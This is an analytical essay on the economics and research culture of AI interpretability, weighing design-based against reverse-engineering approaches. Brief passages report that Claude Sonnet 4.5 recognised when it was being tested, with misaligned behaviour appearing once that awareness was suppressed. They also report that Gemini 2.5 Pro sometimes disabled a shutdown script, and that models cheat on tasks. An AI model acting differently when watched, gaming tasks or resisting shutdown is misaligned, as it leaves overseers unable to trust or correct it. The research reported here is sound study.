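A team can also take a model that somebody else has pretrained, replace or add some parts, and train it a little further. This takes little compute because it uses little text. Training Llama-3.1-8B on another billion tokens takes 6 × 8 × 10⁹ × 10⁹ = 4.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about 34 H100-hours at 40% of peak speed. Meta pretrained it on 15,000 times as much text. Teams often use distillation, in which the converted model learns to reproduce the original's probabilities for every possible next token. These probabilities give the converted model more information per token than the text alone. The original model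 also has to run on each token, which raises the compute from 6 to 8 FLOP per parameter per token, or to about 45 H100-hours in total.

Memory is a bigger obstacle. The usual training method stores about 16 bytes per parameter, so updating all of an eight-billion-parameter model takes around 128 gigabytes, which exceeds the memory of a single H100. Many teams therefore freeze most of the original weights and train only the new parts.

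Pearce and colleagues converted TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters, to use bilinear MLPs. They fine-tuned it on about 400 million tokens with a single processor, gradually making its activation function linear, and its final loss was close to the original model's. TinyLlama's developers had pretrained it on 3 trillion tokens, about 7,500 times as many.

Chung-En Sun and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, built concept bottleneck large language models in a similar way. For text generation, they started with Llama 3 8B and added a layer trained to recognise a short list of concepts, such as the topic of a news story or whether a review is favourable. A second, unlabelled layer carries everything else the model needs. If that layer learned the concepts too, a user could turn a named concept up or down without changing the text. To prevent this, the researchers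 trained a classifier to detect the concepts in the unlabelled layer, and trained the model to make the classifier fail. The resulting model is easier to control on the listed concepts, but the lists were much shorter than Steerling-8B's, which has 33,732 concepts.

Conversion can also make an existing model sparser, as Yan and colleagues did with GPT-2 small. Like reverse-engineering, all these projects rely on pretraining that a company has already paid for. This affects which interpretable models people can build, because a design close to a standard transformer can inherit most of its weights, while a team whose design works in a completely different way inherits little and has to pay for the training itself.

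A successful conversion shows that a model with interpretable parts can hold the capabilities of the original. It doesn't show that such a model could have learned them from scratch, because a network may be able to represent a good solution that training would never find. This hardly matters to a developer who only wants an interpretable product, but it matters for a claim about the efficiency penalty, because the total cost includes the standard model's pretraining, even though someone else paid for it.

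A readable circuit in a converted version of Llama 3 is only indirect evidence about Llama 3 itself, because the two models may compute the same answers differently. A company that deploys the converted version avoids this problem, because its users then depend on the model that researchers can read. But a concept layer added near the output still leaves the earlier computation unexplained, as Steerling-8B's module does.

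### Studying a released interpretable model

Once a developer releases an interpretable model, outsiders can experiment on it for the same price as on any open-weight model of its size. Gao and colleagues published the weights of all the sparse models in their experiments, along with the pruned circuits and code for displaying them. The finished models are small by current standards and easy to run. Neuronpedia also hosts pages for their Python models, where visitors can browse individual neurons without installing anything.

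The release has already let Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim run their test of individual weights on one of these models without training it themselves. Interpretable designs need outside checks like this because most of the favourable evidence comes from the teams that built them.

Guide Labs' *Steerling*, the software package for Steerling-8B, needs about 18 gigabytes of memory, so it runs on a 24-gigabyte gaming card. A user can look up a concept's number in a spreadsheet and use that number to steer the model. The model doesn't work directly with Hugging Face's transformers library, so tools built for that library need extra code. The package also leaves out the function that traces an output to the training data.

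With this package, someone could check the concepts' labels or patch activations in the layers before the concept module. Most of the budget for a thorough audit would go to salaries.

The released weights come from a single training run, so they are less useful for testing a new design. A researcher who suspects that 5,000 well-chosen concepts would work better than 33,732, or that the module should not have a residual, would have to repeat the pretraining. New concepts would also require text labelled with them. Guide Labs has published neither training nor fine-tuning code, so although the package's documentation permits fine-tuning, users have to write the code themselves. The company has also limited the weights to research and evaluation while it reviews the licences of its training data.

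A researcher could partly get around this by freezing Steerling-8B's transformer and training only a new module on its final activations. Training on a billion tokens would take about 13 H100-hours. However, the transformer adapted to the old module throughout its own training, so a poor result might mean only that the new module was added too late.

### From a first result to a frontier model

A first result on an interpretable architecture now costs hundreds of dollars in computing, and a respectable one at two billion parameters costs perhaps $7,000 to $16,000. The two approaches therefore differ much less in entry cost than the price of Steerling-8B suggests. The remaining difference at this stage is mostly in how much labour is needed and how interesting the result is. With $300, a newcomer can study a capable eight-billion-parameter model by reverse-engineering it, but can only pretrain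 a model that struggles with simple questions.

Labour becomes expensive once a team tries to match the standard transformer. The speedrun's standard design has had 36 contributors. In April, METR attributed about 21-fold of the 31-fold speedup to relatively simple improvements. One entrant saved 30% by switching to a new software library for attention, which a design with unusual attention might not be able to use. In July, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and estimated that each further 1% now takes about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500. At that rate, closing a 20% gap in speed would take 18 such steps and about $46,000 of labour. This estimate is very rough, and early gains on an untuned design should come more easily, but it is still many times the price of the processors.

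At larger sizes, compute is again the main cost. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports a cost of $2.75 million for its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, based on 1,024 H100s running for 56 days at $2 per GPU-hour. The Allen Institute had developed the recipe on models of seven billion parameters or fewer and then quickly applied it to the larger one, so the figure includes little experimentation. An interpretable version could use the same recipe and baseline, but its team would have to pay for a new run, multiplied by whatever efficiency penalty the design has. Commercial frontier models take far more compute. METR notes that it may be impossible to see how a new pretraining method performs on a frontier model without first spending millions of dollars on training.

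Karpathy estimates that the cost of reaching GPT-2's level has fallen by a factor of about 2.5 a year. A team trying to match GPT-2 gets the full benefit of that drop, but it helps less with matching the current frontier, because frontier developers use the same savings to train larger models.

Developers of very large models sometimes adopt ideas from cheap experiments, so the inventors don't have to pay for a large-scale test. The Muon optimiser, a method of updating weights, first appeared in the speedrun, and the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later used it at scale. They had an obvious reason to try it, since a better optimiser makes training cheaper. An interpretable architecture with a penalty of 1.2 would make training 20% more expensive, so a developer would have to value interpretability enough to accept both the extra cost and the risk that the design fails.

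## Whether cost explains where researchers work

A university group can now test a small interpretable model for a few hundred dollars, so a shortage of compute can't keep researchers out of the design approach altogether. It could still keep them from the large runs that would persuade other people to adopt the approach. According to step 4 of the cost argument, this shortage has decided where most researchers work. That step rests on the assumption that most of them do reverse-engineering, and the figures for that are poor.

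### Counting the researchers

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* gives the most useful estimate of where researchers work. This annual survey sorts the field into research agendas and roughly estimates how many full-time staff each one has.

| Agenda | Estimated full-time staff |
|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | 100–200 |
| Sparse coding (mainly sparse autoencoders) | 50–100 |
| Monitoring concepts in a model's activations | 50–100 |
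| Pragmatic interpretability | 30–60 |
| Interpretable-by-design models | no entry |

The survey's part on "safety by construction" mostly covers other work, such as formal guarantees on an AI system's outputs, so some design work is counted in the other totals. For example, the reviewers name Leo Gao under both reverse engineering and sparse coding, although his team pretrained the weight-sparse transformers. In the introduction to *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, they also warn that they are not specialists in most of these subjects and spent only about two hours on each entry.

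If we take the estimates at face value, 150 to 300 people work on reverse engineering and sparse coding combined. Guide Labs' technical report has nine authors, so the design approach would need 17 to 33 such teams to match that number. The reviewers went through a year of alignment papers and forum posts and are unlikely to have missed that many teams. So most effort within AI safety probably goes to trained models, though nobody knows the ratio.

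In machine learning as a whole, it is unclear even which approach has more researchers. Concept bottlenecks, decision trees and similar models have a large literature, much of it from outside the alignment community. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) divides interpretability into an intrinsic paradigm, which holds that only models designed to be explained can be explained, and a post-hoc paradigm, which holds that black boxes can be explained too. This division of opinion doesn't show which side is larger. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' survey of 184 papers recorded which models researchers studied, but it didn't compare the two approaches.

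Funding figures are no better. The *Shallow review* lists funders without amounts, and its entry for sparse coding is "everyone, roughly". A proper count would need a sample of papers from the main conferences, separate totals for people, papers and compute, and a rule for mixed projects like that of Gao and colleagues, who trained an unusual model and then reverse-engineered it. No such count appears to exist. Step 4 is therefore an attempt to explain a split that is likely in one research community but hasn't been measured in others.

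### A run that no single team can start

The phrase "cost, more than expected payoff" also needs a narrower meaning. It should apply only when researchers pass up a project that would have been better value because no team has the budget to start it. Choosing a cheap project that teaches almost as much as an expensive one doesn't count, because that is good value for money.

Suppose 400 teams have 500 GPU-hours each. Their combined 200,000 GPU-hours would be enough for one pretraining run like Steerling-8B's, which took 161,000. No team alone could start such a run, however promising, because each has only about 0.3% of the GPU-hours it needs.

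Whether this does harm depends on how much the large run would be worth. If an ordinary 500-hour project yields one point of useful knowledge on average, the 400 teams produce 400 points by working separately. The large run would require 322 of them to pool their entire budgets, leaving 78 to carry on as before.

| Expected value of the large run | Total if 322 teams pool | Total if all work separately |
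|---|---|---|
| 250 points | 328 | 400 |
| 322 points | 400 | 400 |
| 500 points | 578 | 400 |

If the run is worth 500 points, the teams lose 178 points by working separately, and the budget limit is the cause. If it is worth 250, they should work separately with or without the limit. In both cases an observer sees 400 teams doing small projects, so the absence of large runs is not evidence for step 4. A defender of that step has to argue that a large run would have been worth more than the 322 projects it would have replaced.

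The example also shows that whether anyone can start a large run depends more on how concentrated compute is than on the total. A single laboratory with 161,000 hours could start one, but if every team's budget doubled to 1,000 hours, no team could do so on its own, even though together they would have enough for two.

Real teams can pool resources, as physicists do to build particle accelerators. But a large run commits everyone's budget to one design, may fail, and makes a doctoral student one of very many authors. A student whose 500-hour project fails can begin another the next month. Individual researchers may therefore have good reason not to pool resources even when doing so would benefit the field.

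### Other explanations for the split

Researchers who study trained models give several reasons for their choice, and they would have most of them on any budget.

One reason besides cost is that the models people need to understand are dense. Amodei considers it basically unacceptable for humanity to be ignorant of how very powerful AI systems work, and when he wrote his essay he thought such systems might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. On that timeline, a new architecture that took a decade to catch up would be too late. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a late 2025 post by Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, gives an example of what work on existing models can do. Anthropic's alignment tests had found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model had become much better at recognising when it was being tested. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction in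 the model's activations that represented this awareness and subtracted it, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. Researchers could not have learned this about Sonnet 4.5 by studying a different, more readable model.

Researchers also expect interpretable models to lose to their competitors. Nanda's team acknowledges some progress on such models but sees no sign that the techniques will become cheap enough for frontier models. Their objection concerns the models' efficiency penalty rather than the cost of the research. In a 2025 interview with the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, Nanda said that a monitoring method which doubled the expense of running Gemini would double the budget Google needs for it. An architecture with an efficiency penalty of 2 has the same effect. Giving research groups more computing power wouldn't answer this objection, so it is a reason to expect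 little benefit from the research.

Personal influence may also explain where researchers work. Students tend to learn the methods their supervisors use, so one enthusiastic founder can influence a generation of researchers. According to Amodei, Chris Olah was one of the first people to attempt a systematic programme for understanding everything inside a neural network. Olah pursued it at Google and then at OpenAI, and when he and Amodei left to start Anthropic, they made it central to the new company. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had found the supposed inscrutability of neural networks depressing until he came across Olah's work on image models. He later worked for Olah at Anthropic, and he now leads a team and mentors newcomers. His interviewer estimated that the field had grown in five years from a handful of people to potentially hundreds.

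In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a long-standing sceptic of the field blames a "genius worship culture" around Olah for the approach's years of dominance. That can't fully explain it, because the approach also met opposition. Amodei mentions cultural resistance in universities and reports that a machine learning conference rejected a popular workshop on the subject for reasons that seemed like pretexts.

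Finally, many researchers find reverse-engineering more rewarding as science. Nanda compares it to biology, where nobody designed the organism and the pleasure is in finding out how it works. He once studied a small model that had learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, and found that it used an elegant trigonometric method nobody had taught it. Reverse-engineering can also uncover knowledge that no designer could have listed in advance. In a study Nanda describes, researchers at Google DeepMind took chess problems that AlphaZero could solve and grandmasters couldn't, extracted the concepts AlphaZero was using, and taught them to the grandmasters, who felt they had learned something new about the game. A model limited to a fixed list of human concepts could not have represented these ideas, though a design with room for unnamed concepts, like Steerling-8B's, might.

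Amodei adds a reason to keep interpretability out of training even if it were free. He compares interpretability to a test set, which loses its value once developers train on it, and advises companies to be very hesitant to train production models on the output of interpretability tools. An outside critic raised a similar objection to Steerling-8B. Amodei's warning applies directly to a loss that rewards a model for showing the right concepts, but less clearly to weight sparsity, which doesn't reward any particular explanation.

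These explanations could all be true, and cost could still have played a role. Mentoring may have worked so well partly because experiments were cheap, since a supervisor can give a student a two-week project on a released model and go over the results with them. In that case, low cost would have helped the field grow even if nobody chose the field for that reason.

### Rudin, Guide Labs and the case for design

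Supporters of the design approach think the field has misjudged the payoff. The classic statement of this view is *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), by Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. Rudin argues that a separate explanation of a black box must sometimes be wrong. If it agreed with the black box on every input, it would be an equivalent model, and people could use it instead. If it agrees on 90% of inputs, it misleads users about the other 10%, and they don't know which ones those are.

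Rudin also disputes that interpretable models must be less accurate. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. On data from Florida, a short list of rules about age, sex and number of previous offences predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS did. She expects such results when many different models fit the data almost equally well, because at least one of them is likely to be simple.

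She counts cost among the reasons people neglect such models, but not as the main one. She accepts that building a good interpretable model can take a lot of computation and expert knowledge. But she also describes obstacles that even a large supply of compute would not remove. The belief in a trade-off discourages researchers from trying, universities teach them deep learning instead of interpretable methods, and standard software offers little support for interpretable methods. Companies can also charge for a black box whose workings they keep secret.

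Rudin's evidence is strongest for tables of meaningful facts, such as a defendant's record. Nobody has found a short list of rules that can write an essay, so her argument applies to language models only by analogy. Guide Labs is trying to make the case for language models with an actual model. Julius Adebayo, its co-founder and chief executive, calls the study of already-trained models "reading tea leaves" in his essay *Interpretable Intelligence* (2024, updated March 2026), and gives two kinds of evidence. First, when researchers randomised the last layer of an image classifier, 15 attribution methods still produced plausible pictures of which parts of an image the broken model was supposedly using. Second, sparse autoencoders with random parts have matched fully trained ones on several standard tests, and trained ones find different features when they start from different random numbers.

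He concludes that tools can't fix the problem, because ordinary training doesn't require a model to organise its knowledge in any particular way. For a tool to work reliably, researchers have to train the model to have the structure the tool is designed to detect. If he is right, the low cost of reverse-engineering has led people to spend years on results that don't mean much.

The randomisation tests undermine the methods they cover, but they don't cover activation patching, because a broken model would give visibly different answers. They also don't show that Guide Labs' alternative works better. Adebayo describes Steerling-8B as "fully transparent by design", but the company wrote in its technical report three months later that it was not a fully transparent model. He also reports that suppressing concepts reduced the model's harmful outputs from 80% to 29%, a larger reduction than fine-tuning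 on 10,000 labelled examples achieved. This result could change other researchers' estimates of the benefits of interpretable pretraining, but so far it is the company's measurement of its own product.

### Laboratories that could afford either

If small budgets explain the split, organisations with plenty of compute should divide their effort differently. Their published work offers a rough test.

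| | Training models to be interpretable | Studying models already trained |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Weight-sparse transformers (2025) | Dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4 (2024) |
| Anthropic | SoLU models of up to 50 billion parameters (2022) | Feature dictionaries, circuit tracing, natural language autoencoders |
| Google DeepMind | No comparable run that it has published | Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2, then simpler methods |
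| Guide Labs | Steerling-8B (2026) | Earlier critiques of such methods by its team |
| Goodfire | Plans for "intentional design" of training | Tools and research on existing models |

Google DeepMind is the clearest case against the budget explanation. Gemma Scope took about as much compute as pretraining Steerling-8B, so DeepMind's interpretability researchers had a budget of that size in 2024, and they used it to train dictionaries for ordinary models. In their 2025 post, they say they learned little in their first six months of work on sparse autoencoders and that the technique didn't justify the field's level of investment. Their assessment partly agrees with Adebayo's diagnosis, but they responded by moving to simpler methods on the same dense models rather than by training an interpretable model.

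Anthropic had the money to train interpretable architectures, and did so at a large scale in 2022. It found only a small gain at the largest size and then concentrated on studying models that had already been trained. It more likely changed focus because of this result than because it lacked funds.

OpenAI fits the budget explanation better, since it has ample compute and its researchers trained interpretable models from scratch. But those models are small, so the example shows little about what a large budget makes possible. OpenAI also continued to study dense models with autoencoders.

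A company's total compute is only a rough guide to how much its interpretability team can use. Processors assigned to the team can't train or serve products, so managers may approve a project on a flagship model more readily than a pretraining run for a model that nobody plans to sell. This might lead even a rich laboratory to favour reverse-engineering. Gemma Scope shows that at least one team still got a large allocation of compute.

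The start-up Guide Labs is far smaller than any of the three laboratories, yet it paid for the interpretable pretraining run that they didn't attempt. Goodfire, another start-up, announced a $50 million funding round in April 2025, with Anthropic among the investors. That is more than 100 times the highest estimate of the computing cost of Steerling-8B, yet Goodfire built its business on applying interpretability to other organisations' existing models. The difference between the two companies is easier to explain by what their founders believed and wanted to sell than by cost.

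Goodfire's plans have since moved closer to the design approach. Its *Intentional design* compares training to an "astronomically expensive lottery ticket", because developers choose the data and objective but find out what the model has learned only after training it. The company's *On optimism for interpretability* sets the goal of moving from powerful but unreliable AI to intentionally designed systems. Goodfire wants to use what it learns from trained models to control later training. Reverse-engineering would then be a step toward design, and a count that assigned each project to only one of the two approaches would not show that connection.

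Small teams don't fit the budget explanation either. Backpack language models came from Stanford, and concept bottleneck language models came from the University of California, San Diego. Limited compute kept these projects small, but it didn't push the researchers into reverse-engineering. The evidence from small and large teams therefore suggests that budgets affect the scale of design work more than they affect who does it.

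### What cheaper pretraining should change

If cost determines where researchers work, cheaper training should lead more of them to design interpretable models. Training has become cheaper. For example, matching GPT-2 now costs less than it once did. There also seem to be more interpretable language models than before, with several new designs in 2025 and 2026.

But the number of reverse-engineering papers has grown as well, so the share of design work may not have changed. A test would have to follow that share over several years and allow for improvements in open-weight models over that period, which make reverse-engineering more attractive. Nanda's team says that models have become far more interesting to study because they now cheat on tasks and recognise tests, among other behaviours. A student in 2026 can pretrain a GPT-2 for the price of a dinner, or spend the same money studying a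 far more capable model. Both options have improved, and the theory doesn't predict which will attract more people.

Prices have also fallen most visibly for small models, which university groups could already afford. The budget explanation mainly concerns convincing demonstrations at several billion parameters, which small teams have only recently been able to afford. The Puro-2B recipe came out only in 2026, and papers using it to test an interpretable architecture would take a year or more to appear, so it is too early to count them.

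An experiment could distinguish between the explanations better than a trend could. A funder could invite interpretability groups to apply for compute, give a random selection of them 100,000 GPU-hours each with no conditions on the topic, and compare their later projects with those of the other applicants. If the winners mostly trained bigger dictionaries, that would suggest a shortage of compute hadn't been what kept them from interpretable pretraining.

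### What researchers said in late 2025

Researchers' own explanations are the most direct evidence of motive. Nanda told newcomers that the field needs only modest compute, but when he explained his own change of direction to 80,000 Hours, he talked almost entirely about what he expected the research to achieve. He entered the field hoping that people could understand neural networks almost completely. He now thinks this hasn't worked out and that no method will guarantee that a model isn't deceiving people. He says he has gone from pursuing a low chance of something enormously important to pursuing a high chance of something moderately important.

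His team's post turns this view into a way of choosing projects. A researcher picks a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, finds a measurable task on today's models that tracks progress on it, and tries the simplest methods first. In one project, the team studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. Interpretability methods that use a model's internals were expensive to apply to such a large model, so the team began by reading the model's written reasoning. The model seemed confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When the researchers changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, and they ended the investigation.

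So even a team at Google chose a method because it was cheap, although it could have afforded the expensive methods had it needed them. Its rule is that faster methods give more insight per unit of time. That rule would favour quick experiments even if compute were free, because the researchers' time would still be scarce. Budgets matter more for people outside the big companies, and the post adds that simple techniques may help them even more, since these techniques need less compute and infrastructure.

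Gao replied a few days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, writing for himself and not for OpenAI. He defends the goal of fully understanding neural networks, and he too bases his case on the expected benefits. He compares less ambitious methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, when switching to a proper debugger often reveals several wrong assumptions at once. He also thinks an alignment method is more likely to keep working on future systems if people understand why it works now.

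As evidence of progress, Gao compares the 2022 circuit for choosing a name in GPT-2 with the circuits in his team's sparse models. The older circuit used over two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left the MLPs unexplained. The sparse models' circuits need about half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviours of roughly similar complexity. Gao concedes in a footnote that the comparison is awkward, because his team trained new models while the earlier researchers explained an existing one.

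Gao doesn't expect his approach to reach the frontier. He values each model in his planned series for what researchers can learn from it about building the next, so he doesn't mind that the models can't compete as products. A participant in the forum discussion *Insofar as you've missed reality's ontology* similarly argues that an interpretable model 100 times behind the frontier would still be very valuable for developing a theory of intelligence.

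Cost influences Gao's choice of methods. He has called interpretable pretraining a downside of his team's approach and has mentioned a variant of the sparse autoencoder that might give him sparse circuits without training new models from scratch.

Both posts also describe pressures besides compute and expected payoff. Nanda's team admits interpretability researchers, themselves included, are strongly biased towards techniques that feel exciting and sophisticated. Gao says the most rigorous tests of a circuit currently give every method a score of zero, and that nobody wants to publish a paper whose results look no more impressive than the last one. This gives researchers a reason to use weaker tests.

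These statements count against the idea that leading researchers wanted to train interpretable models but couldn't pay for it. They are weaker evidence about other researchers, because Nanda and Gao work for companies with enormous amounts of compute and both were writing to persuade others. A doctoral student with one processor may never consider a 161,000-hour run, and so would not mention cost as the reason for rejecting it. Budgets can limit which projects people think of at all, and interviews are a poor way to detect that.

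### Whether the cheap path is a mistake

Critics often accuse researchers of studying what is easy to study rather than what is likely to answer their questions. Open-weight models and ready-made tools are the easy option here. Nanda's team, which works in the field, has a similar complaint about GPT-2 small and other tiny models. It no longer considers them good default subjects, because they are so unlike frontier models that a researcher can easily end up studying quirks that don't generalise.

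Some people think the team's new approach has the same fault. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post by one critic, objects to judging the work by a chosen downstream measure, since understanding may prove useful in ways nobody can specify in advance. A commenter on the DeepMind post similarly argues that Newton and Darwin couldn't have explained beforehand how their theories would be useful, and might never have begun if they had needed results within ten years. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from small improvements.

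Defenders of cheap experiments argue that they teach more for the same money. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argues for work that researchers can check on today's models, and points out that simple steering beat more complex methods in Anthropic's audit of Sonnet 4.5. His team aims to drop any idea that shows no sign of working within two weeks. The budget of one Steerling-8B run would pay for 322 projects of 500 GPU-hours each. If only 5% of those succeeded, researchers would have 16 useful results, and they could apply what they learned from each project to the next. The large run is a single attempt, and researchers have to make most of its important choices at the start.

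That comparison works only for questions that can be answered with a small project. Patching experiments on Llama would not have revealed the harm that Guide Labs' masking schedule did at full size, however many were run. 322 cheap projects on dense models provide almost no information about whether an interpretable architecture stays efficient and readable at eight billion parameters.

Researchers running cheap experiments also need a good way to tell success from failure. Those working on sparse autoencoders ran many experiments and got steadily better at reconstructing activations from few features. Nanda's team later concluded that nobody knew what those improvements meant for understanding a model. The team had expected classifiers built on autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. Running experiments quickly helped only once the team had started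 testing its methods on practical tasks.

Whether the field should move some effort towards design depends on the value of the next project, which may differ greatly from the value of the average project. If 150 to 300 people already work on reverse-engineering and sparse coding, the most obvious discoveries there may already have been made. Nanda's team advises researchers to look for less explored settings for this reason. So even someone who thinks the design approach is less promising overall could reasonably want a few more people to try it. The advice wouldn't apply if the approach is neglected because it doesn't work, and Anthropic's experience with SoLU is some evidence of that.

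A mixture of approaches also makes it less likely that the whole field will make the same mistake. One commenter on Gao's post was glad that OpenAI and Google DeepMind were taking different directions, because everyone benefits as long as both publish their results. Closed laboratories don't always publish, though.

### Who could pay for a shared run

These sums are small for the field as a whole. If 100 to 200 reverse-engineering researchers each earn $150,000 a year, an assumed figure, their salaries total $15 million to $30 million. Renting the computing used to train Steerling-8B would cost roughly 1% to 3% of that. No team in the invented example could afford a large run, but a foundation that already supports dozens of researchers could. The *Shallow review* lists several such funders for sparse coding, including the Long-Term Future Fund and Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

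If any large funder could have paid for a suitable pretraining run, the obstacle must be that nobody proposed one, that funders doubted its value, or that no institution existed to organise it. Doubts about its value are a judgement about payoff. The lack of an institution is closer to what defenders of step 4 have in mind, but fixing that would take coordination, which lower prices alone wouldn't provide.

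Governments have enough processors to pretrain an interpretable model. Isambard-AI, a publicly funded supercomputer in Bristol, has about 5,400 Nvidia GH200s. Steerling-8B's pretraining took 161,000 A100-hours. Judging by peak speeds, that is equivalent to about 51,000 hours on the newer GH200s, so 1,000 of them could finish in a little over two days if they ran as efficiently. But public computing centres usually divide their time among many projects, and a committee may hesitate to give so much of it to one unproven architecture.

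Open training projects are probably in the best position to try interpretable pretraining. Marin already has the staff and software for a large run, and a standard model to compare with. If interpretability carried no efficiency penalty, an interpretable version of that model would cost $70,000 to $140,000 in computing. Frontier companies could pay for this much more easily, and Amodei says Anthropic is investing in interpretability start-ups. But he also hopes interpretability will give Anthropic a commercial advantage, so a company that funds a run may want to keep the best results to itself.

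Organisers of a shared run would still have to choose whose design to train. They could first ask competing teams to train small versions alongside matched standard models, and put them all through the same readability tests. They could then fund the most promising design at two billion parameters before paying for eight billion. Astronomy committees allocate telescope time in a similar way, by comparing proposals from groups that could not build their own telescopes.
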